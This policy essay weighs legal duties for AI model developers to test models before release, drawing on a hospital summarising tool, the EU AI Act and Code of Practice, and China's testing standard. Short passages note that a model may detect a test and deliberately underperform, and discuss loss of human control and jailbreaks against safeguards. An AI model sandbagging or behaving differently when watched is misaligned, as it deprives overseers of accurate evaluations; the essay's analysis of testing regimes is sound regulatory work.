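# Requiring AI model developers to run broad safety evaluations before release to downstream users

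## The AI supply chain and the proposed testing duty

The proposal would legally require a company that trains a general-purpose AI model to test it for a wide range of harms before supplying it to firms that build products on it. The tests would cover bias, privacy leaks and unreliable answers as well as catastrophic dangers such as help with making weapons.

A general-purpose model (also called a foundation model, and abbreviated to GPAI model in EU law) is trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Developers train a language model largely by having it guess missing words in an enormous body of text, with no particular task in mind. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast this with older single-task systems, such as one that scores loan applications, where the developer knew the final use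 and often worked alongside the customer. People can adapt a general-purpose model without knowing how it was built, and for uses its developer doesn't know about, so it is no longer obvious who should do the testing.

### Three organisations behind one product

A company that sells hospitals software for summarising clinical notes might pay to use another firm's language model because training its own would cost far too much. The firm that trains the model is the upstream developer, the company that builds the summarising software with it is the downstream developer, and the hospital that provides the software to its doctors is the deployer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list several other participants, including data suppliers, cloud hosts and app stores, and note that one firm can have more than one role.

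Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, built a very similar product on OpenAI's GPT-4. The tool condenses a patient's notes, and UC San Diego Health tested it before deployment. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. In August and September 2024, ten physicians ran the tool on recent patient records in a test environment and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by type. They counted 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints of missing information, five of invented or wrong facts and one of possible bias. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe.

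An upstream developer in OpenAI's position chooses the training data, sets the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and knows its own test results. It normally has neither the downstream developer's instructions to the model nor any hospital's records. Epic wrote the instructions, a single fixed prompt for every clinic and specialty. Kahl and colleagues think this explains part of the missing information, since emergency physicians and primary care doctors look for different things in a chart. Testing GPT-4 by itself would not have revealed this problem with Epic's prompt.

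The hospital had the records and the clinicians, so it was the best placed of the three to notice a missing transplant assessment. But it could fix very little, because Epic controlled the prompt and the choice of model. The tool also had a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the notes and summary together, which in one case left room for only two notes. The hospital could only decide whether to use the tool and tell its doctors to check the summaries against the chart.

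Upstream developers have a better chance of finding bias. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took care notes on 617 older people from a London local authority, made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones, and Llama 3 also produced the swapped copies, which may have helped it a little. Still, the same notes gave different results with different models, which suggests a fault in the model that its developer could have repaired for every customer at once. However, Rickman found the fault using a local council's files.

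Downstream testing for patient safety seems to be rare, at least in published work. The reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. The checklist also reports that published hallucination rates (how often a model invents content) range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Given that range, a hospital would learn very little about its own software from a single figure supplied by the model's developer.

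Lawyers need to distinguish the model from the product around it because different firms are responsible for each. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that the model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and that the system is the model plus an interface and any other components. They discuss a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added had led the model to produce the material. Under these definitions, Epic's prompt is part of the system, while Gemma's gender bias belongs to the model.

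### What the upstream developer can still see and change

How much control the developer and the downstream firm each have over a model depends on how it is supplied. In the most common commercial arrangement, the model stays on a server, and the customer's software sends it text and receives text back through an interface. The customer can still customise the system through integration, which means surrounding the model with instructions, tools, data sources and filters without changing its parameters. The upstream developer can add safeguards, change the model or withdraw it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the product of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, identifies this control as the main safety advantage of keeping a model closed. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, observes that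 a firm using a model this way may understand it in outline but lack the specialists to monitor its risks, or any means of correcting errors inside it.

Developers routinely withdraw models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers get at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, or less if safety or compliance requires it. On 26 March 2026, two months after the San Diego results came out, OpenAI shut off the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the version in Epic's tool, on its own interface. A company whose product depends on a retired model has to switch to a successor, and anything learned from testing the old model needs checking again.

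Even when a model stays on a server, its developer may not be able to see how people use it, because customers often reach it through a cloud company. Microsoft states that it does not pass customers' logs or content to the developers of the models it hosts, and that its servers have no live connection to those developers. If our summarising company bought its model this way, the upstream developer would not see any of the summaries.

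Hosted fine-tuning gives the customer more control over the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and a downstream developer that changes the model itself in this way is a modifier. The summarising company might upload a few thousand summaries that doctors had approved. The host runs the training and keeps the resulting model on its own machines, so it can inspect both the data and the outcome. Microsoft's service rejects training data with too much hateful, violent or self-harm content, then tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Such checks would not detect a model's tendency to leave out information. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027, although their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI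 retires the base models.

With an open-weight model, the downstream developer downloads the weights and runs them wherever it likes. A hospital supplier might prefer this because patient records then never leave the building. The upstream developer cannot see how the model is used, and it cannot patch or recall the copies. It can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but Partnership on AI concedes that such licences are hard to enforce. It also relays a suggestion that open models should be tested to a higher standard because so few remedies remain after release. However, Williams and colleagues think a developer that modifies a model with direct access to its weights may be better able to find and fix the risks it has introduced than one that fine-tunes through an interface.

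### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a planned test of what harmful things a model can do or tends to do, and of how well its safeguards hold. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) find in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that developers' evaluations typically combine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), red teaming (experts trying to make the model fail), field trials under controlled conditions, and longer-term studies of impact.

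Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes one such test, of whether the model could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws, so the testers used an old version, in an isolated setting and without some of the browser's defences. They gave the model 50 different starting points and five attempts at each, 250 in all. An attempt scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for full control. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred tries. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so the testers removed those two and repeated the test, and it still outperformed its predecessors.

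Because defences were missing, the score measures the model's skill more than the danger to an ordinary Firefox user. But outside testers also found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, although it failed against a simulated industrial system. Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. No pre-set score required this decision, and the company notes that its written safety policy did not require it either. Anthropic later released a newer model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general release with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners.

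The Firefox test is a severe-risk evaluation, which covers only large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, weapons or loss of human control. Broad evaluation also covers everyday harms. Anthropic ran such tests on the same model, covering political bias, stereotyping, child safety, responses to users at risk of self-harm, and false statements of fact. At least one developer therefore already does much of what the proposal would require, though it does so voluntarily and designs the tests itself.

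It is less clear what a broad evaluation can establish when it isn't tied to a particular use. Testers can see whether an attack on a browser works, but whether a summary is good depends on who will read it. Wang and colleagues add that a single-task system has an obvious test, in which its developer holds back some cases with known answers and counts the errors, whereas a general-purpose model has no single task to test. Safety engineers face a similar problem. McDermid and colleagues write that the same humanoid robot poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory. Car-industry standards let a supplier analyse a part separately from any vehicle, but one of the three researchers, who advised on such an analysis of an electric motor, found it harder than analysing an actual design because the engineers had to work through every arrangement in which a carmaker might install the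 motor.

### What a testing duty has to settle

A legislature that requires developers to test their models must decide first who owes the duty, and then which harms the tests must cover. The duty could fall on the upstream developer, on firms that modify the model, on everyone who builds a product with it, or on some mixture. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop gave the model's provider primary responsibility for safety evaluations, and gave firms that adapt the model or build applications a secondary role. A list of harms confined to weapons and cyberattacks would omit a dropped transplant assessment, and a list long enough to include it might have no clear stopping point.

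A testing duty could apply to all general-purpose models or only to those above a threshold, usually set by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The EU AI Act limits its evaluation duty to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Any testing duty must also specify when a modified model counts as a new one.

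"Before release" is ambiguous when a model reaches users in stages. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review. By the time Anthropic published its full evaluation on 7 April, some outside pilot users had also tried early versions. The testing duty could apply at any of these points, and again at each update.

Legislators would also have to decide what the developer must pass on. The summarising company might receive the full results, a short summary or only a list of unsuitable uses. Brown argues that a firm that has further trained a bought-in system on its own data still needs to know how the original developer trained and tested it, because otherwise neither can judge the whole system. Anthropic let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview before release, but a law could leave checking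 to the developer, require an independent auditor or give the job to a regulator. A law could also require testing without requiring developers to act on the results. Legislators would have to add that requirement separately and set the score that should stop a release.

Views on these choices fall into roughly four camps. Supporters of the proposal want upstream developers to test broadly, because they can fix a fault once for all their customers. Others would have developers test only the most capable models, and only for severe risks. A third camp would regulate uses, leaving the clinical software to health regulators, liability law and the contracts between the firms. The fourth would require the developer to test the model and any firm that modifies it to test what it has changed.

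They disagree partly about values, but a good part of the dispute turns on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Do test results still hold after someone has modified the model and built it into a product?
- If the law makes one firm test, does the other do less?
- Do downstream firms get the information they need from upstream ones?
- Can a regulator enforce the duty along a chain in which the model, the product and the patient may be in three different countries?

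## The case for broad testing by the model developer

Supporters of broad upstream testing made most of their case in 2023, while European lawmakers were deciding whether the AI Act should cover general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 draft attached most duties to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so those duties did not apply to a model with no fixed use. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to cover these models, but its version exempted any developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse.

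A group of researchers and campaigners objected to both versions in April 2023. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should have to examine their models for many kinds of harm before release, regardless of how customers later used them. More than 50 people and organisations signed it, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published similar work that year.

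### A flaw in the model reaches every product

One argument for broad testing by the developer has three premises: a product inherits the faults of the model it uses, hundreds of products may use the same model, and the firms that build those products usually can't remove the faults. If all three are true, the best time to look for faults is before the developer supplies the model to anyone.

Gebru and colleagues point to models that reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data, and others that produced hate speech against minorities. They think these harms will occur however a customer adapts the model, and that only changing the model itself can address them. In an explainer published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown describes the developer's mistake as a single point of failure.

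The third premise is too strong as stated, because a customer can filter out anything that looks like a phone number. Still, each customer would have to learn about the fault and then build the filter. The first premise fits Gemma's gender bias better than it fits the omissions in the San Diego summaries, some of which probably came from Epic's prompt.

Supporters could also argue that a single customer's small test is a poor way to find a rare fault. If a fault appeared in one of every thousand answers, a hospital that read 147 summaries, as the San Diego doctors did, would have about a 14% chance of seeing it at least once, while a developer that checked 2,000 answers would have about an 86% chance. The comparison assumes that the fault is as common in the developer's tests as in the hospital's notes, which may well be false.

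### Only the developer has the data and the staff

Tracing a fault to its source requires the training data, the model's parameters and people who understand both, which the developer has and its customers seldom do. Supporters conclude that the developer should be responsible for finding and fixing faults, because giving that duty to a firm that can't carry it out achieves little.

Brown gives the example of a recruitment product. A software firm fine-tunes a general-purpose model on its clients' hiring data and sells the result to employers, who use it when choosing between applicants. Brown proposes that the model's developer test for bias and report the results in a model card, a short standard document about a model's data, performance and limits. The software firm would have similar obligations as it refined the tool, and an employer could show the card to the equality regulator. European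 civil society groups proposed much the same division of responsibility in a 2022 letter that Brown quotes. They warned that moving every obligation downstream would make systems less safe, but they left human oversight and additional accuracy testing to the firms closest to where the system is used.

Access to the training data matters more for explaining a fault than for noticing it; Rickman noticed Gemma's gender bias without it. Even the developer may not be able to explain what it finds. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) find that current research offers little insight into how training choices lead to unfair results in use. They dispute the common view that careful selection of training data will make a general-purpose model fair. They want developers to study how their design decisions affect fairness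 and disclose whom they supply, or at least release enough information for outsiders to do the research. This duty is weaker than having to pass a bias test, but probably more realistic.

### Who profits and who controls the design

Supporters also argue that it is fair to make the developer do the testing, because it chose the model's data and design and profits from products built on the model. In their view, a company that profits from a risk it controls should bear the burden of checking that risk. The developer should therefore have to show that its model is acceptably safe, rather than leave customers to discover that it isn't.

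Without such a rule, Gebru and colleagues expect developers to sell unbranded systems and leave the legal duties to whoever puts a name on them. They compare the Council's exemption to online privacy notices, which rarely inform people about how companies use their data. The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar view in March 2023. In guidance that Brown quotes, the Commission told companies to consider foreseeable misuse at the design stage and called merely warning customers "hardly sufficient".

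The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) bases this burden of proof on the US Food and Drug Administration's approach. A drug company must demonstrate at several "approval gates" that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Riskier and more novel products face more tests, and the agency has legal powers to see trial results and patient data. A similar regime for AI would go well beyond a testing duty, because a regulator would have to agree to the release. The analogy is weaker on effectiveness, because a drug trial measures a drug against a stated use and a general-purpose model doesn't have one.

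Brown's legal precedent is *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 case in which New York's highest court held that Buick could not sell a car without simple tests of its component parts. Neither the buyer nor the dealer had much insight into how Buick made the car. However, the part that failed was a wheel from another manufacturer, and Buick assembled the finished product, so Buick's closest equivalent in AI is arguably the downstream developer. The case supports placing duties on companies that know more than their customers, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of two such companies should have those duties.

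Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, would divide duties by who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits and who can deal with it. By these criteria, the developer is responsible for design and training, and a hospital for supervising the tool in its wards. Gebru and colleagues would accept most of this. They say that downstream firms "should certainly be accountable" for the context in which they use a model, and object only to holding them responsible for data and design choices that someone else made.

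### The European Parliament's Article 28b

The European Parliament adopted something close to the full proposal as its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. Members passed the amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's record of the procedure. Article 28b of the amendments, printed in the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), put duties on the provider of every foundation model, with no compute threshold. The definition covered any model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

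*AI Act*, by the law firm CMS, summarises the article. Providers had to comply before placing a model on the market, whether they supplied it alone, inside a product, as a service or as open source. They had to use design, testing and analysis to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to document any risks they couldn't remove.

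Providers also had to achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand the model's workings), corrigibility (how readily they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. The article suggested assessing these qualities through model evaluation, documented analysis and extensive testing. It cited the involvement of independent experts, here and in the clause on risks, only as an example of a suitable method, so a provider could probably have complied using its own staff.

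Providers would also have had to check their training data for bias, run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and keep its documentation for ten years. *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, by the law firm Fieldfisher, called the documentation duties extremely extensive. Companies that only used a foundation model would have had no duties under this article, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains, although other parts of the Act might have applied to them.

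Article 28b did not list required tests or set a pass mark. The developer of the model in our hospital software would have had to consider risks to health, but it was unclear whether a general medical benchmark would have counted as "appropriate" or whether only a trial on real notes would have been enough. Regulators and standards bodies would have had to settle this later, but they never did because negotiators limited the evaluation duty to the most capable models.

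### China's testing standard

China has been much more specific. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. Companies that must file their services with the authorities carry out a safety assessment under this document and submit the report. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes it as the standard for the security assessment in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The Standardization Administration of China has since published a successor to TC260-003, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main numbers. GB/T denotes a recommended standard, so its practical force comes mainly from the filing process.

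Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content contrary to "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Another five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two apply to services with higher safety needs, including medical information, and they are grossly inaccurate content and content that fails to help the user. The company tests for these risks with three banks of questions:

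| Test | Questions in the bank | Answers sampled by hand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain any of the 31 risks? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% contain none |
| Does the model refuse questions it should refuse? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

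The company must also use software to check at least 1,000 answers to the first question bank, with the same 90% threshold. It must update the questions at least monthly and reassess the model after an important upgrade. Under the 2024 document, the company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor.

Up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 can therefore contain a listed risk. How worrying this is depends on how provocative the questions are, and a company that assesses itself can write its own questions. The list is also weak on severe risks, because none of its 31 entries names malware or biological or chemical weapons. In 2024 the committee asked providers to pay attention to these risks but set no specific test for them. The contents of a broad list also depend on who writes it. The first group of risks covers political speech that the European Parliament would have wanted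 to protect.

Gebru and colleagues warned against rules that turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise", and China's standard resembles one in some ways. One of the standard's suggested methods for making a model safer is to train it with a bank of risky questions and then retest it. Unless the company keeps those questions separate from the ones in the assessment, a high score may mean only that the model has learned the answers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

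The duty falls on the "service provider", meaning anyone who offers generative AI to the public through an app or a programming interface. This includes a developer that sells public access to its own model and a company whose chatbot runs on somebody else's. The definition doesn't obviously include a developer that only publishes a model's weights. In 2024 the committee's only clause on the supply chain required a provider that built on a third party's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. The 2025 standard omits this clause. Providers should now disclose their use of a foundation model, but assessors treat even that as optional for services with an interactive interface. Officials may still ask for a filed model in practice, but China's written rules require broad testing of public services more than testing of models before they pass to other firms.

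### What one test would save

Testing by the developer should cost less overall, because products built on the same model need many of the same checks. If every customer runs those checks, the work grows with the number of products, whereas the developer can run them once and customers can rely on the results.

The Chinese numbers can be used to make a rough estimate of what testing costs. A company starting from nothing needs 3,000 questions, and people have to read at least 1,600 answers. I assume that it takes 15 minutes to write and check a question and three minutes to judge an answer, that labour costs $50 an hour, and that the model has 100 business customers. Writing the questions then takes 750 hours and costs $37,500. Judging the answers takes 80 hours and costs $4,000, so one complete test costs $41,500. The estimate leaves out computing costs and the monthly updates.

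| Arrangement (100 customers, assumed prices) | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Every customer writes its own questions and tests | $4,150,000 |
| The developer tests once and customers rely on the result | $41,500 |
| The developer tests and shares its questions, and every customer retests | $441,500 |
| The developer doesn't test, and customers share one bank of questions | $437,500 |

On these assumptions, the developer's single test costs 1% of what 100 separate tests would. But most of the saving comes from sharing the questions, and a government or industry body could achieve that by publishing a question bank, without any duty on the developer. The last two rows may offer a better argument for upstream testing, because once somebody has written the questions, the developer's own run adds only $4,000 and might catch a fault before 100 customers receive it.

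Tests that need specialists, like Anthropic's attempts to attack Firefox, could cost far more than this. Higher costs would strengthen the argument if customers would otherwise run the tests themselves. Many wouldn't, judging by how rarely published studies of medical summarisation analyse the risks to patients. Where no customer would have run the test, the duty adds $41,500 to total spending and pays for additional testing.

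Tests of the finished product are still necessary. If the San Diego doctors spent 20 minutes on each of their 147 summaries, at $150 an hour (both figures are assumed), the work took 49 hours and cost $7,350. At that rate, 100 similar trials would cost $735,000, even if the developer had already tested the model. Customers might also test less once the law required the developer to test, which would save them money but might make them less safe.

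### Uses that nobody foresaw

Critics say that no developer can test for uses it doesn't know about. Wang and colleagues make this objection most carefully. The same model might write children's stories, draft legal documents and suggest computer code, and each use raises different worries: unsuitable material for children, leaks of a client's secrets, security holes in the software. They argue that a rule for the model in general has to ignore these details. It is left mostly with technical properties such as size and training compute, so it ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They add that benchmark scores for general abilities are often only weakly related to performance on real tasks.

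Gebru and colleagues reply that a developer doesn't need to imagine every use to look for the main ways a model can cause harm. They regard a model's adaptability as a reason to regulate it, since a fault can surface in places nobody anticipated. Teichmann likewise thinks developers can foresee generic risks such as toxic content, disinformation and help with malware. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that a law listing high-risk uses also depends on foresight, and that such lists are too static for models that can learn new tasks.

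These replies work well for harms that a tester can recognise without knowing the user, such as a leaked medical record or a working cyberattack, which are problems in nearly any product. They work poorly for omissions like the missing transplant assessment, which matter only to some readers. Gebru and colleagues partly concede this, writing that no stable standard of evaluation covers the full range of harms and that tests for bias will differ by country and application. Raman and colleagues think a developer's general assessment can still give customers a useful rule of thumb about a model's biases. Broad testing by the developer is easiest to defend as a minimum of that kind.

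### Small and open-source developers

The other main objection is that a universal duty would be hardest on the developers with the least money. In its comments on the Parliament's text, Microsoft (2023) warned that a "one-size-fits-all approach" could create "insurmountable barriers" for open-source developers, and asked for proportionate requirements for models without a commercial deployment. Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023. Brown describes a note, allegedly leaked from Google, whose writer thought the resources needed to train and experiment had since fallen from those of a major research organisation to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". If each such experiment counted as a new foundation model, hobbyists would have to run the same tests as Google.

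The arithmetic supports the critics. At the assumed price of $41,500, a developer with 100 customers could recover the cost by charging each $415. A developer with two customers would need to charge each $20,750, and one that gives its model away could not recover the cost this way.

Supporters answer that an exemption moves the cost to other small firms. Brown quotes the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who warns that shifting responsibility downstream excuses the companies best placed to reduce the risks and gives smaller ones duties they can't afford to meet. Microsoft had also argued that regulating foundation models would hurt start-ups and small businesses, but the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, disagreed. Small companies that build on models and small companies that train them have different interests, and a law can't fully protect both by moving the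 same duty between them.

The law could adjust its testing requirements to the developer. US drug regulators already require more tests for riskier and more novel products, and Raman and colleagues want guidelines on which models should face which rules, so that the law doesn't overburden companies with few resources. A publicly funded bank of test questions would also help, since writing the questions makes up about 90% of the estimated cost. Some of the questions would have to stay unpublished, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.

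The right requirements for open-weight models are harder to determine. Teichmann thinks the law should relax some duties for their developers, who give up control of a model once they release it, whereas the suggestion from the Partnership on AI workshop was to test open models more strictly. These positions conflict less than they seem to. A developer keeps control until it publishes the weights, so Teichmann's reasoning applies mostly to monitoring and repair after release, and gives little reason to excuse the developer from testing beforehand.

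## The case for testing only the most capable models for severe risks

A narrower law, requiring evaluations only of the most capable models and only for severe risks, would spare most small developers. The EU eventually chose a version of this approach. California and New York have passed laws aimed at similar models and harms, but these mainly require developers to disclose what they do.

### Why severe harms are different

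A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records can find a missing transplant assessment by comparing the summary with the chart, but it will probably never find out that the same model could help someone make a nerve agent, because none of its doctors will ask. The company that sells the software is just as unlikely to find out, and it has little commercial reason to check because the victims would not be its customers. Anyone who wanted such help would more likely use the developer's own chatbot or download an open-weight model, so there might be no downstream company involved.

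Downstream firms can't contain these harms either. If the summarising company found a dangerous ability in the model and switched off its product, people could still use that model through other products.

Testers also need access that customers seldom have. To learn what an attacker could get from a model after defeating its safeguards, they want a version that doesn't refuse requests, and normally only the developer has one.

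Few developers would have to do this work. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* refers to a "small number" of providers, and they can afford testing better than most. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's voluntary code by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. If five people spent 20 days on each of four severe risks, at $100 an hour, their labour would cost $320,000. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million. The testing would add around 2% to that. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, the same tests would cost more than twice as much as the training.

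Supporters can also argue that tests for severe risks are better developed, because testers can judge many of the results without knowing who the user is. This is most true of cyberattacks. It is less true of voter manipulation, because the result depends on the voters and nobody can ethically run a real campaign to find out. Tests for loss of control can also mislead, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

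### How negotiators narrowed the Parliament's text

The European Parliament's Article 28b, which covered every foundation model, met opposition from national governments in autumn 2023. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed some transparency rules for all foundation models and stricter rules for the most powerful. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules of this kind. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, and they worried about holding back European developers such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American ones.

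Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. The Parliament kept a binding evaluation duty, but only for models with systemic risk, which the deal identified mainly by a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission thought at the time that only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded it. Because negotiators narrowed the scope partly to reach an agreement, the narrower scope isn't good evidence that testing smaller models would achieve little.

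### Documentation for all, evaluation for a few

The final Act sets two levels of duties. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk.

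The technical documentation must cover the model's testing process and evaluation results. But Article 53 sets no minimum amount of testing, so a developer that ran only a few benchmarks could apparently comply by recording them.

Article 51 defines the upper level as models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. This may happen before training begins, because developers book computing power in advance. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute, but it can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with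 good safeguards still poses risks that need ongoing assessment.

Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and older ones must comply by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information that month, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

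Training compute is a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it in advance, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. A model can also gain ability after training, by reasoning at greater length or by producing many answers and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that does this extra work. The second model would fall below the EU's threshold, and the Commission could designate it only after someone noticed what it could do.

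### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 is brief, and most of the practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

A signatory writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept, and approves the framework at least two weeks before release. During development, the signatory runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It must then complete a full assessment before release.

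The full assessment starts with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and sexual images made without consent. The developer then keeps only the systemic risks, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

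Four risks go on the list whatever the developer concludes about the others:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including making such weapons much easier for a malicious person to obtain.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence, such as large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers.

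For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario might describe a criminal group that uses the model to find flaws in hospital networks.

#### Testing what the model can do at its best

The developer then evaluates the model, using methods such as benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so testers can find abilities they weren't looking for.

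A careless test can make a model look safer than it is. The Code therefore requires elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it, rewriting its instructions, or giving it tools or more computing time. Testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and reduce the risk that it will detect the test and deliberately underperform. They must also attack the safeguards, for instance with fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

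Test conditions should also resemble the model's expected use. If the developer knows that customers give similar models access to a web browser, its testers should provide one. The upstream test then uses some knowledge of downstream products, but only where it bears on a systemic risk, so OpenAI would not test Epic's prompt for summarising patient notes, for example.

The developer combines the results with other evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

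#### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. They must have relevant expertise and be financially and managerially independent of the developer. The developer must give them adequate time, information and access. However, it also chooses the evaluators, and explains its choice to the AI Office.

There are two exceptions. The first is for models similar to one already considered safe. The second applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The developer may then go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal if many developers are competing for a few specialist testers.

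#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A developer might put a model that can find known software flaws in one tier and a model that can break into a defended network in the next. The developer must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or someone defeats the safeguards.

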